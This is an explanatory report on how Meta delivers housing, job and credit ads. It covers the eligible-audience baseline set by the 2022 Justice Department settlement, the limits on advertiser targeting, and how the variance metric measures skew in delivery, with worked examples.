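# The eligible audience as a baseline for measuring discrimination in ad delivery, and the limits on advertiser targeting

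## How does an ad reach the people who see it, and where can discrimination enter?

The eligible audience of an online ad is roughly everyone on a platform who could have seen it. Regulators and researchers use it as a reference population. When a platform shows an apartment listing mostly to men, or a job ad mostly to white users, the imbalance means little unless we know the mix of people who could have received the ad. In 2022 the US Department of Justice settled a case over discriminatory housing ads with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and the settlement made the eligible audience the official baseline. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives its definition: users who match the advertiser's criteria and who received at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the previous thirty days.

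The advertiser first chooses who may see an ad, which is called targeting. The platform's automated system then chooses which of those people actually see it, which is called delivery. According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), which explains the company's ad system and its response to the settlement, public concern began with targeting and later moved to delivery. An advertiser can be scrupulous about targeting and still reach a lopsided audience, because it does not see how the platform delivers the ad.

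### From the advertiser's form to the screen

A landlord in Ohio who wants to advertise an apartment on Meta picks an objective (visits to her website), describes the audience she wants, uploads a photo and some text, and sets a budget. She also has to declare that the ad offers housing, which removes many of the usual targeting options. If 400,000 users fit her final settings and her budget pays for 5,000 displays, at least 395,000 of those users will not see the ad, and the landlord does not choose which users will.

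When a woman in that audience opens Instagram and a slot for an ad comes up, too many ads are available for Meta to score each one fully. Meta (2024), describing its retrieval software, puts the pool at tens of millions of candidates, which the software cuts to a few thousand before larger models rank them. This cut is personalised, so the landlord's ad can be dropped for this woman before any auction takes place, even though the landlord's settings include her.

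The ads that survive go into an auction, which Meta decides by a score:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The bid is what the landlord will pay for the action she wants, here a visit to her website. She probably never names a figure. Imana and colleagues explain that advertisers generally set a budget and Meta bids for each user on their behalf, without reporting the individual bids. The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely the woman who might see the ad is to click, based on her behaviour on and off Facebook, the content of the ad and the time of day. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes models that use histories of thousands of events, such as views, clicks and purchases. One model condenses the history in advance, and a second, faster model combines the result with information about the ad. Ad quality reflects factors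 such as how often people hide the ad and whether its wording is sensational. Meta also adjusts the calculation to spend each budget at a suitable pace, and the corrective system it built after the settlement works through that adjustment.

The ad with the highest total value appears on the woman's screen, and that single display is an impression. Reach is the number of different people who see the ad, and the two measures can differ widely. If 500 men see the apartment ad once each and 100 women see it five times each, the impressions are split evenly between the sexes, but the ad has reached five times as many men as women.

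### Three places where groups can come to be treated differently

US law protects different traits in different markets. The Fair Housing Act covers race, color, religion, sex, national origin, disability and familial status, which mainly means having children at home. Federal employment law covers race, color, religion, sex (including pregnancy, sexual orientation and gender identity), national origin, disability, genetic information and age (for people 40 and over). The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. State laws add more traits, and the list that Meta compiled from major federal and state laws includes military status, source of income and firearm ownership.

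The most obvious way to disadvantage one of these groups is through the audience settings. An employer who excludes everyone over 50 from a job ad makes the discriminatory choice, using a tool the platform supplies.

Discrimination can also enter, less visibly, through the data that feed the delivery models. A model that takes a user's sex as an input may predict clicks more accurately, but it may also steer housing ads by sex. Meta describes an effort to remove such inputs from the models that deliver housing, job and credit ads in the US and Canada. The effort covers characteristics people report on their profiles, inputs whose names suggest a protected trait, and the interest categories Meta had already withdrawn from advertisers. This is worth doing, but a model can still infer a good deal about a person's sex and age from a long record of what they view and buy, even without a column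 labelled "sex". Meta concedes that the behavioural summaries in its corrective system are likely to correlate somewhat with the demographics at issue.

Finally, discrimination can appear in the outcome of delivery. An ad can go mostly to one group even when the advertiser chose a broad audience, the platform removed the sensitive inputs, and nobody intended that result.

### Why neutral settings can still produce a skewed audience

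The estimated action rate can skew who sees an ad. If the models predict that men are more likely to click on an ad, the ad scores higher for men and wins more of the auctions to reach them. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran Facebook ads with identical targeting. A bodybuilding ad could go to an audience more than 80% male, and a cosmetics ad to one more than 90% female. They then made the images over 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but the image data remained in the file. Delivery still differed by image. Viewers' reactions could not explain the difference, so the software must have classified the ads itself.

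Better models would help if such predictions are wrong, but the predictions may also be right. Corpus and Koenecke (2026) point out in *Into the Unknown* that where groups really engage at different rates, even a perfectly accurate model will produce skew, and forcing the shares to match will somewhat reduce the platform's performance.

Competition from other advertisers is harder to see, because it operates even when the predictions for the landlord's own ad are identical for everyone. With invented numbers, suppose her only rival is a clothing shop:

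| User | Apartment ad | Clothing ad | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | $1.00 × 2% + 0.01 = 0.03 | $2.00 × 2% + 0.01 = 0.05 | Clothing |
| Man | $1.00 × 2% + 0.01 = 0.03 | $2.00 × 0.5% + 0.01 = 0.02 | Apartment |

The landlord's ad has the same score for both users, but it loses the auction for the woman because the clothing shop is also bidding to reach her. The landlord would have to bid more than $2.00 to reach her, but only more than 50 cents to reach the man. A small budget spread across many such auctions will reach mostly men.

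Who sees an ad also depends on who is online while it runs. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) lists differing sign-on rates and time-of-day effects among the causes of skew that neither the advertiser nor the platform directly controls. An ad whose budget runs out by noon will miss people who open the app only after work.

### The science-careers ad

The early evidence on competition comes from *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019). Working with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, Lambrecht and Tucker ran the same plain Facebook ad in 191 countries, targeted at men and women over 18. The website initially offered at most 20 cents per click. It raised that limit, to no more than 60 cents, in 29 countries where the ad was reaching too few people, and paused each country's campaign once more than 5,000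 people had seen the ad.

Men received about 2.53 million impressions and women about 1.98 million, so men's share was 56%. The gap was widest at ages 35 to 44, where men received 45% more impressions than women, compared with 15% more at ages 18 to 24. Counting people instead of impressions widened the gap, because women who saw the ad tended to see it more often than men did.

Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men did, at 0.167% against 0.131%, which counts against the explanation that the models had learned women were less interested. Lambrecht and Tucker also used World Bank data to check whether the gap in who saw the ad followed national differences in women's schooling, employment or legal equality, and found that it did not.

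Lambrecht and Tucker then considered price as an explanation. They couldn't tell from the average price of a click whether women cost more to reach. The website paid almost exactly the same for a click from either sex, about 12 cents, but it had set one maximum bid for everybody. If women cost more, it would have lost auctions for them rather than paid extra, and the average price doesn't include lost auctions. So Lambrecht and Tucker collected the bids that Facebook recommended for each group, which were about 5 cents higher for women on average and roughly 10 to 12 cents higher for women between 25 and 44. One possible reason comes from an online retailer's data, in which women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to put something in the shopping cart, which makes them worth more to shops. In Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, Tucker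 expects the same economics to affect housing ads.

Lambrecht and Tucker call the price explanation suggestive, which seems right because they could not observe the auctions, and recommended bids are only a proxy for competition. The price premium for women also doesn't closely match the gap in impressions across ages. It was about 8 cents for women over 55, although the gap there was fairly modest. Delivery favoured men in all of their small follow-up tests on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter, but men also clicked more on Instagram, so price can't fully explain the result there.

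The budget experiment by Ali and colleagues is stronger evidence. They kept the ad and the targeted audience the same and changed only the daily budget, from $1 to $50. The people who saw the ad were over 55% male at very low budgets and under 45% male at high budgets. The ad's appeal to either sex had not changed, but with more money it won more of the auctions to reach women.

Lambrecht and Tucker also tried to correct the skewed delivery by running separate campaigns for men and women and balancing the spending by hand. Facebook refused the ads because its rules against discriminatory targeting barred advertisers from excluding either sex from an employment ad.

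### Seventy percent compared with what?

Suppose the landlord learns that 70% of the people who saw her apartment ad were men. To tell whether delivery favored men, she also needs to know what share of the users who fit her settings were men. If it was 50%, delivery raised men's share by 20 percentage points. If it was 70%, delivery didn't change their share, and if it was 85%, delivery lowered it by 15 points.

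In the science-careers study, the measured skew depends on the baseline. Lambrecht and Tucker report that men were 41% of Facebook's active users worldwide but 56% of its profiles. The ad's audience was 56% male, which is 15 points above the first figure and equal to the second. Neither comparison is quite fair, because pausing the ad at 5,000 viewers in each country gave small countries far more weight than their share of Facebook's users. A better baseline would be the mix of men and women in each country's own audience. The study's regressions compare men with women within each country, which in effect treats an even split as the norm, so some of the measured gap could come from countries where most users are men. The budget experiment avoids this problem because every budget level drew on the same audience.

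A more recent case has the same problem. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google Search in 2024. The agency wanted the ads to reach men and women equally, in line with the state's population, and by that standard delivery leaned towards users whom Google labels male. But search ads appear to people who type relevant queries, and women own only 39% of US businesses. If the people searching resemble existing owners more than the general population, an audience that is 45% female would fall short of the agency's goal but exceed women's share of the searches. The agency may well be right to want an even split, since it aimed to keep the ownership gap from widening. But that is a judgment about what public advertising should achieve, and it is separate from whether Google's delivery favoured men among the people available.

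The eligible audience is a baseline for measuring discrimination in delivery alone, because it already reflects the advertiser's targeting. If the landlord could restrict her ad to men, an all-male audience would match the baseline.

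## What may advertisers of housing, jobs and credit not target on?

Until 2019 Facebook let landlords exclude some groups of people from seeing an ad with a single setting. Excluding people by race took slightly more effort, because Facebook didn't ask users their race. It instead assigned some users an "ethnic affinity" based on the pages and posts they liked, and advertisers could exclude people by affinity. In October 2016 Julia Angwin and Terry Parris Jr., reporters at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, bought a Facebook ad aimed at people looking for homes and excluded users with an African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic affinity. Facebook approved the ad about fifteen minutes later. The company argued that an affinity was not the same thing as a race.

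ProPublica tried again in November 2017, after Facebook had said that its software would catch such ads. Facebook approved all of the dozens of rental ads that the reporters bought, which excluded, among others, African Americans, Jews, Spanish speakers, mothers of high school students and people interested in wheelchair ramps.

These purchases proved that the tools worked, but not that real landlords used them. The evidence that advertisers actually used them came from job ads. In December 2017, ProPublica and The New York Times reported that dozens of employers, including Verizon, Amazon and Facebook itself, had limited recruitment ads to particular age groups. In September 2018, ProPublica found 15 employers, including Uber, that had advertised jobs to only one sex. Neither investigation measured how common such targeting was.

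### The two settlements

By the end of 2018, the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), the American Civil Liberties Union, the Communications Workers of America and others had taken legal action against Facebook, which settled with them in March 2019. Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, announced the terms in *Doing More to Protect Against Discrimination in Housing, Employment and Credit Advertising*. Advertisers of housing, jobs and credit would no longer be able to target by age, gender or ZIP code. They would choose from a much smaller set of other categories, none of which described or appeared to relate to a protected class. Facebook also promised a public tool for searching all current housing ads in the US, including ads the searcher would never have received.

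The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with housing discrimination later the same month. The charge described a map tool that let advertisers draw a red line around an area and keep the ad from everyone living there. HUD went further than the private settlement by objecting to Facebook's delivery of housing ads as well as to the targeting options.

Facebook chose to have a federal court hear the charge, which passed the case to the Justice Department. The two sides then negotiated for three years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) reached the court on June 21, 2022, the same day as the complaint it resolved. Meta denied liability and paid a civil penalty of $115,054. Most of the agreement's new terms concerned delivery. On targeting, paragraph 9 mainly let the federal government enforce limits that Meta had already accepted in the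 NFHA settlement.

### A test based on names

Paragraph 9 of the agreement bars two kinds of targeting option from housing ads. The first is a "direct descriptor", an option whose name directly describes people in a class that the Fair Housing Act protects, such as "women". The second is an option "semantically or conceptually related to" such a class, which the agreement defines as one whose name appears to be associated with the class or its members. The second kind includes Facebook's old ethnic affinity options. Even if Facebook argued that an affinity for African-American culture was not a race, the option's name was clearly associated with one.

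The test is based on the name of a targeting option, not on who is in it. Suppose Meta offered an interest in Spanish-language television and another in bass fishing. The first would probably fail because its name suggests a national origin, while the second would probably pass even if nine in ten of the users in it were men. A statistical test would catch more options, but Meta would have to estimate the sex and race of the users in each one and then decide how much imbalance was too much. Regulators can apply a test of names by reading a list before anyone runs an ad.

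Meta made the first judgment about each option, since the agreement covers options that "Meta determines" fall under the test. To add an option to the housing form, Meta had to send it to the Justice Department, which had thirty days to object under the same test. If the two sides couldn't agree, Meta needed a court's approval to add the option.

The agreement covered only housing ads, so it didn't require Meta to show the government new targeting options for job or credit ads. The test didn't cover age either, because age is not a protected trait under the Fair Housing Act. Paragraph 9 doesn't mention ZIP codes or a minimum radius, and a ZIP code doesn't name a race, even if the area it covers is segregated. The limits on ZIP codes and radius came from the 2019 settlement and Meta's own policy.

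### The end of Special Ad Audiences

To build a Lookalike Audience, Meta's software takes a source list, such as a company's current customers, and finds other users who resemble the people on it. If the customers are mostly white, the users it finds may be too. Under the 2019 settlement, Meta replaced this tool for housing, job and credit ads with a modified version called a Special Ad Audience. The 2022 agreement required Meta to stop delivering housing ads through Special Ad Audiences by December 31, 2022, and to keep the original Lookalike tool out of housing ads.

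Meta had made no such promise to the U.S. Department of Justice about job or credit ads, but it withdrew the tool for those ads too. Cormican (2022) described this as the company's choice in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*, on Meta's developer site. One rule for all three markets is simpler to run, and it would have been awkward for Meta to defend keeping a tool for job ads that it had just given up for housing ads.

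### The rules Meta applies now

Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, the company's instructions for developers, lists the current limits. Meta last updated it in May 2026. For ads in the US and Canada they are:

| Setting | What the advertiser may choose |
|---|---|
| Age | 18 to 65+, with no narrower range |
| Gender | All genders |
| Places to include | Any city, address or map pin, together with everything within at least 15 miles (25 km) of it |
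| Small or special areas | No ZIP codes, neighborhoods, metro areas or electoral districts |
| Places to exclude | None |
| Interests | Only those on a list Meta has approved, and none to exclude |
| Demographics and behaviors | None |
| Lookalike Audiences | None, either to include or to exclude |
| Saved audiences | None |
| Custom Audiences | May include or exclude them |
| Bid multipliers | None |

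The software enforces these limits when the advertiser submits the form. An employer who labels an ad as a job ad and then targets ages 25 to 40 gets an error message, and the ad doesn't run until the employer changes the setting. Meta also offers developers a command that converts an existing campaign by resetting gender to "all" and widening the radius to the minimum allowed.

The minimum radius and the ban on excluding locations work together. A circle with a 15-mile radius covers about 700 square miles, more than three times the land area of Columbus, Ohio, so a landlord there who drops a pin on her building also reaches most of the surrounding suburbs. If Meta still allowed exclusions, she could draw the required circle and then cut out the neighborhoods she didn't want, leaving roughly the audience she could once select by ZIP code. In Europe the minimum radius is only 15 km, which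 covers a little over a third of the area of a 25 km circle.

The baseline depends on the ban on bid multipliers, which let an advertiser bid more for some people in an audience than for others. Suppose an employer includes everyone but bids a tenth as much to reach women as to reach men. Women remain in the eligible audience, so the baseline looks balanced, but the ad loses most of its auctions for women. Anyone who compared the baseline with the people who saw the ad would blame the platform's delivery for the employer's decision.

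Some of the limits now apply to all advertisers, not just those of housing, jobs and credit. Meta has stopped accepting new exclusions by interest, demographic or behavior, apart from certain exclusions set for a whole account, according to its software change log, *Version 22.0* (2025).

The rules block benign targeting as well as harmful targeting. US law allows some housing to be reserved for older people, yet a retirement community can't target its ads by age. An engineering firm with few female applicants can't target its job ads at women. Meta doesn't ask why an advertiser wants to single out a group, and a policy based on motive would be hard to enforce because an employer can easily invent a good one. The same rigidity stopped Lambrecht and Tucker from balancing their science-careers ad by hand.

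### Which Custom Audiences remain allowed

An advertiser builds a Custom Audience from its own data, such as an uploaded file of customers' email addresses or a record of people who visited its website or opened its app. Meta says that housing, job and financial ads can still include or exclude Custom Audiences, and its published rules don't bar any particular kind.

Meta nearly restricted which customer lists advertisers could upload to target housing, job and credit ads in the US. In late 2024 it announced that some lists would become ineligible. The December 2024 version of Meta's *Special Ad Categories* told advertisers that from March 2025 they would have to remove those lists and certify that the remaining ones were not based on certain types of information. LiveRamp, which supplies such data, explained in *Meta Restrictions for Data Marketplace Segments* (2024) that the limits would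 cover segments bought from a data marketplace and lists shared between ad accounts in different business portfolios.

Meta then dropped the plan. It now says in its version 22.0 log that the rollout "will not proceed", and LiveRamp had told its customers the same by August 27, 2025. The limits are not in force, although the older text about ineligible lists still appears below Meta's correction and the developer instructions still describe how to check whether a list is eligible.

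Advertisers can still get around these limits by uploading their own lists of people. An employer can't choose to target men or particular ZIP codes on Meta, but it can upload a list made up entirely of men, or of people who all live in three ZIP codes. The name test doesn't prevent this, because the advertiser can name the list anything. An employer who did this deliberately would break Meta's policy against wrongful exclusion and could well break the law. But an employer can also produce a skewed list unintentionally, by uploading its past applicants. Researchers have found that even the permitted targeting options can produce heavily skewed audiences.

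Meta has also changed its position on expansion, in which its software shows an ad to people outside the interests or lists the advertiser picked if they seem likely to respond. In December 2024 Meta disabled the expansion of interests for these ads, but by May 2026 it listed this as supported, along with the expansion of Custom Audiences. Unlike the old targeting, expansion doesn't let advertisers exclude anyone, but it does shift part of the choice of audience from the advertiser to Meta.

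### Which ads the rules cover, and where

Meta began requiring the declaration for US ads on December 4, 2019, and applied the limits to ads already running in February 2020. It extended the rules to Canada on December 3, 2020, and to Europe on December 7, 2021. The rules apply to companies based in the US wherever their ads appear, and to companies elsewhere if their ads reach the US, Canada or the parts of Europe that Meta covers. A Brazilian employer advertising only in Brazil still has to fill in the field, but may answer "none".

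Credit ads in Europe are an exception on age. Advertisers may choose a narrower age range to meet industry and local requirements, so a lender in Europe can leave out age groups that a lender in Ohio has to include. If a lender does so, the eligible audience for its ad already excludes those groups, and a comparison with that audience can't reveal the effect of excluding them.

In January 2025 Meta widened the credit category to "financial products and services", with the same limits as housing and jobs. Meta's *2025 Out-of-cycle changes* (2025) gives January 14 as the date of the technical switch, but the company's pages differ on whether the requirement took effect for campaigns on January 14 or January 21. The wider category is compulsory only for advertisers based in the US or reaching people there. In Canada and Europe, the requirement still covers credit but not other financial products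 and services.

The categories can overlap. Under the U.S. Department of Justice agreement, an ad is a housing ad if it offers a specific chance to rent or buy a home, or if it offers a mortgage, homeowner's insurance or an appraisal. A bank's mortgage ad therefore falls under both the housing terms and Meta's financial category.

### How Meta knows what an ad is for

These limits apply only once someone has labeled the ad. The advertiser labels it first, by choosing housing, employment, financial products, politics or "none" when creating the campaign. (The political category has its own authorization rules and does not limit targeting.) Since March 31, 2020, Meta has required an answer even from companies that place ads through its developer tools and do no business in these markets. A business must also accept Meta's non-discrimination policy before it can run ads in these categories.

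An advertiser that wants the full set of targeting options has a reason to declare that its ad falls in none of the restricted categories. Meta therefore also checks ads with machine-learning software and human reviewers, and may pause a wrongly labeled campaign until the advertiser corrects it. Such checks can fail. In 2017, Facebook's review let through dozens of ProPublica's discriminatory rental ads, even though Facebook already had a policy against them.

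Errors in classifying ads matter more than errors in any single targeting setting. If Meta wrongly labels a furniture ad as housing, the shop loses targeting options it was entitled to. If Meta fails to label an apartment ad as housing, the landlord keeps every targeting option, and the ad is left out of the measurements that compare housing ads with their eligible audiences. Enough missed ads could make the system look fairer than it is.

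The 2022 agreement dealt with this by requiring Meta to classify housing ads before approving them and to make reasonable efforts to improve the classification. Every four months, Meta also had to tell the U.S. Department of Justice and an independent reviewer how many ads it had sampled and how many errors it had found in each direction, but the agreement didn't require it to publish those figures. Outsiders can search the public library of active housing ads, but the library leaves out any housing ads that Meta failed to recognize.

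### Google's version

Google has rules similar to Meta's. Its *Restricted targeting in Personalized advertising* sets limits in the US and Canada for housing, employment and consumer finance ads. When Google announced these limits in 2020, it barred these advertisers from targeting by gender, age, parental status, marital status or ZIP code, rather than removing demographic targeting altogether as Meta did.

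The limits constrain the audience less on Google Search, because advertisers there also choose the search terms that trigger their ads. An employer that bids on "jobs for new graduates" will reach a young audience without using an age setting. The eligible audience can therefore be much more neutral on one platform than on another with similar rules.

### Did the limits survive June 2026?

The Justice Department's agreement with Meta ran for four years. *Meta Reaches Settlement Regarding Housing Ads*, a note by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, gives June 27, 2026 as the end of court oversight. Meta's published rules have stayed in place since then.

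In late November 2026, Meta still told advertisers, in the *Discriminatory Practices* section of its advertising standards, to declare housing, job and financial ads and to use only approved targeting options. In May, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded that Meta's public help page listed age, gender, ZIP code, exclusions, Lookalike Audiences and saved audiences as limited or unavailable. ConductAtlas' *Meta Special Ad Category Requirements* captured the page again on November 17 and summarized much the same limits. Software wrote that summary, so it is weaker evidence than Meta's own text, but the two agree.

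The most visible change came a month after the agreement ended. Farah and Jain (2026), in *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0*, told developers that new housing, job and financial ads would have Advantage+ Audience switched on by default if the advertiser had kept the default audience settings or loosened them. Advertisers who set a narrower audience must explicitly turn it on or off. Advantage+ Audience lets Meta's software do much of the search for an audience and treats many of the advertiser's choices as suggestions. Even for ordinary ads, an advertiser using it can't set a minimum age above 25 or any maximum age. So the change continues the shift towards letting the platform decide, without giving landlords any new way to exclude people. Farah and Jain note that other ads already worked this way.

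Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026), a log that runs to November 5, contains no entry that loosens the limits on housing, job and financial ads. But on October 19 Meta introduced "creative audience pairing", which lets advertisers attach an age and gender to a particular image or video instead of to the whole audience. The entry doesn't specify whether these ads can use it, though the standing rules on age and gender suggest that they can't. If they could, an employer might pair a picture of a warehouse with men and a picture of a reception desk with women, while the audience settings still read "all genders".

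The government's power to hold Meta to paragraph 9 ended in June. Meta no longer has to send the Justice Department new targeting options for housing ads thirty days in advance, and the agreement's ban on Lookalike Audiences has expired. Meta could now bring that tool back for housing ads without asking a court to change the agreement, but the Fair Housing Act would still apply.

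## How is skew measured against the eligible audience?

Paragraph 9 of the 2022 agreement limited the audiences that housing advertisers could choose. Paragraph 10 covered how Meta's system then delivered the ads, so it had to define both the people who could have seen an ad and the people who did.

The U.S. Department of Justice agreement defines the eligible audience as users who fit a housing ad's targeting and saw any ad on Facebook, Instagram or Messenger in the last thirty days. The actual audience is every member of the eligible audience to whom Meta showed the housing ad at least once.

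The Ohio landlord's settings match 400,000 users. If 40,000 of them haven't opened any of the three apps for two months, her eligible audience is 360,000. Her budget pays for 5,000 displays, so her actual audience is at most 5,000 people, and fewer if some see the ad twice.

To compare these two audiences, the agreement weights each member of the eligible audience by the number of ads of any kind that Meta displayed to that person in the same thirty days, rather than counting each person once. Someone who saw 900 ads counts thirty times as much as someone who saw 30. A user who saw no ads has a weight of zero, so the thirty-day condition doesn't affect the weighted comparison and matters only when counting people.

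### Why heavy users count for more

Meta says it can't predict which of the people an advertiser selected will use Facebook or Instagram while the ad is running, so it uses recent ad impressions as a forecast. A woman who saw 900 ads last month will probably see several hundred this month, which gives Meta many more chances to show her an apartment ad than it has with a man who opens the app only on Sundays.

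The weighted baseline therefore describes slots rather than people. If Meta placed the landlord's ad in her audience's slots at random, the ad's impressions would on average split between the sexes as the slots do. Any departure from that split must have another cause, such as the predictions, the competing bids, the time of day or chance.

The weight has to be a count of all ads, not just housing ads. The June edition of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) wrongly described it as a count of housing ads only. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted as independent reviewer, corrected the wording in October and applied the correction to all its earlier reports.

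Suppose men had received 65% of recent housing ads because earlier delivery favored them. A baseline built from those ads would include that skew and put men at 65%, so a new ad that went 55% to men would look as if it favored women.

Counting all ads largely avoids this trap. When a clothing shop outbids the landlord for a slot on a woman's screen, that impression still adds to her weight in the baseline, so skew caused by competition from other advertisers remains visible.

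### The three formulas

The measurement needs two shares for each group and one figure that compares them. For a group *g*:

eligible ratio E(g) = ads of any kind shown in the last 30 days to members of *g* in the eligible audience ÷ ads of any kind shown in the last 30 days to the whole eligible audience

delivery ratio D(g) = impressions of this ad shown to members of *g* ÷ all impressions of this ad

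variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |D(g) − E(g)|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each gap counts, not its direction. "Variance" is an unfortunate name because statisticians already use it for the average squared distance from a mean. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), the Meta engineers' technical account of the system, uses "statistical variance" for the usual quantity.

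They also interpret variance as a "shuffle distance", the smallest share of an ad's impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the delivery ratios to match the eligible ratios. The formula includes the half because each moved impression reduces both one group's surplus and another group's shortfall, so it would otherwise be counted twice.

The legal documents call this measure the "earth mover's distance", also known as the Wasserstein metric. While Meta was developing its corrective system in 2022, the agreement required the two sides to discuss the system's performance on this metric every month, but allowed for alternatives. In a joint letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) and Meta agreed to use the earth mover's distance for housing ads shown in the US.

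Earth mover's distance gets its name from picturing one distribution as a pile of earth that someone must reshape into another. It is the amount of earth moved multiplied by how far it travels. For ordered categories such as income bands, moving earth from the lowest band to the highest would add more to the total than moving it one band up. Sex and race have no such order, so every move between groups counts as the same distance, which can be set at one. Earth mover's distance is then just the amount moved, which is the shuffle distance. Guidehouse's written formula is the same half-sum of gaps.

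### A worked example

Suppose an eligible audience has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and the women use Meta's apps more. Meta shows an apartment ad to this audience, and 45% of the impressions go to women.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People in the eligible audience | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average ads of any kind seen in 30 days | 300 | 200 |
| Total ads of any kind seen in 30 days | 300,000 | 200,000 |
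| Share of people | 50% | 50% |
| Eligible ratio | 60% | 40% |
| Delivery ratio of the apartment ad | 45% | 55% |

Against the settlement's baseline:

variance = ½ × (|0.45 − 0.60| + |0.55 − 0.40|) = ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15

Against a head count:

½ × (|0.45 − 0.50| + |0.55 − 0.50|) = ½ × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05

If the ad had 2,000 impressions, 900 went to women and 1,100 to men. Matching the settlement's baseline would mean moving 300 impressions, or 15% of the total, from men to women. That is three times the 100 that would have to move to match the head count, so the measured skew depends heavily on the baseline.

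The choice of baseline can also reverse the direction of the skew. Suppose 55% of the impressions had gone to women. Their share would be five points above the head-count baseline and five points below the weighted one. The variance would be 0.05 in both cases, even though men would be underrepresented under the first baseline and women under the second.

With two groups, the two gaps are always equal, so the variance is the gap for either one. Race has more than two groups, so the gaps can differ and the formula combines them.

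### Four categories of race

The settlement's metrics sort users into four categories: White, Hispanic, African American and Other. Here is an invented ad with 1,000 impressions:

| | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 55% | 63% | +8 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 16% | −4 points |
| African American | 15% | 9% | −6 points |
| Other | 10% | 12% | +2 points |

The absolute values of the gaps add up to 20 percentage points, and the variance is half that, or 0.10. To eliminate it, Meta would have to reassign 100 of the ad's 1,000 impressions, taking 80 from White users and 20 from users in the "Other" category, and giving 40 to Hispanic users and 60 to African American users.

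The variance is only 0.10 even though African American users received 40% fewer impressions than the baseline implies (90 instead of 150). The formula adds up differences in percentage points of the ad's total impressions, so a large loss for a small group can produce a small variance. If African Americans made up 5% of the eligible ratio and the ad reached none of them, the variance could be as low as 0.05, which would still meet the stricter of the settlement's two thresholds.

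"Other" covers everyone outside the first three categories, including Asian American and Native American users. If an ad gained impressions among Asian American users and lost as many among Native American users, the variance would not change.

### Skews the formula can miss

The variance used for compliance has no sign, so it can't show which group an ad favored. Meta's system still uses the direction of the skew while an ad is running, because it can't correct delivery without knowing which group is underrepresented. Meta therefore also writes the variance for a single group as the delivery ratio minus the eligible ratio, keeping the sign.

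The direction of the skew matters across many ads. If every housing ad on Facebook leaned four points towards men, each would have a variance of 0.04, the same as if half leaned four points towards men and half four points towards women. In the first case, a woman looking for a home would be less likely to see any given ad, whereas in the second she would be less likely to see half of them and more likely to see the rest. The data Meta sent to Guidehouse listed impressions by group, so the firm could have worked out the direction, but the compliance metrics didn't require it.

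The agreement also measures sex and race separately. Suppose an audience's slots divide equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. If half of an ad's impressions go to White women and half to Black men, the ad is evenly split by both sex and race. Its variance is zero on both measures, even though no Black woman or White man has seen it. Real delivery is unlikely to be this extreme, but milder skews of the same kind would also go undetected. Meta acknowledges that accounting for combinations of traits would be even harder than adding new traits one at a time.

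Counting impressions instead of people can also hide skew. An ad can reach far more men than women and still have a variance of zero if the few women it reaches see it many times. Imana and colleagues therefore recommend measuring variance by reach.

The weighted baseline fits poorly with reach, however, because women account for 60% of the slots in the worked example but only half the people. An ad that reached each of the 2,000 users once would be equal by head count, yet its variance would be 0.10. Anyone who adopted Imana and colleagues' recommendation would therefore have to decide whether to change the baseline as well.

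Meta leaves a user's impressions out of the calculation for sex if the user's profile gives neither male nor female, and out of the calculation for race if Meta can't estimate the user's race. The same person may therefore be counted in one calculation but not the other. According to Guidehouse's June report, the two totals for the eligible audience differed by more than 20% in about 1.2% of housing ads.

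Chance has the opposite effect, making a fair system look slightly skewed. If Meta placed an ad in 300 slots chosen at random from an audience in which women had 60% of the slots, women's share of the impressions would still differ from 60% by about two points on average. These errors don't cancel out across ads, because variance is positive whether women's share is too high or too low. The effect shrinks as an ad gets more impressions, and the compliance metrics exclude ads with fewer than 300.

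### The baseline during the ad and after it

Meta needs the eligible ratio at two different times, and it can't calculate it in the same way at both.

While the ad is running, the corrective system takes a snapshot after every fixed number of impressions (15 in one of Meta's illustrations) and compares the ad's delivery so far with an estimated eligible ratio. Meta measures the delivery, adding noise for privacy, but forecasts the eligible ratio because it includes people who haven't logged on yet.

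Once the ad has finished, Meta can identify who had the opportunity to see an ad during the run. It uses this to calculate what it calls the realized eligible ratio, and compares the ad's final delivery with that ratio.

The two baselines can differ even if the system works perfectly. In the earlier example, the audience's slots split 60:40 between women and men. If a football final brings many more men onto the apps during the week of the apartment ad, that week's slots might split 50:50. The system, using last month's pattern, would steer the ad to 60% women and calculate a variance of zero. The final measurement would use the actual 50:50 split, giving a variance of 0.10. Meta similarly warns that an unexpected influx of users around a major event would leave some variance that the system could not have addressed.

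Meta's account of the final measurement does not quite match the wording of the settlement. Meta describes a baseline drawn from the period when the ad ran and says it could be used for compliance reports. The settlement weights users by their impressions in the last thirty days. Guidehouse describes the compliance metrics in the same terms, with Meta drawing a fresh sample of the eligible audience on each day of the run. If an ad runs for a single weekend, almost all the activity in a thirty-day window comes from before the ad started. The football final would barely change that baseline, and the ad that went 60% to women would pass with a variance close to zero.

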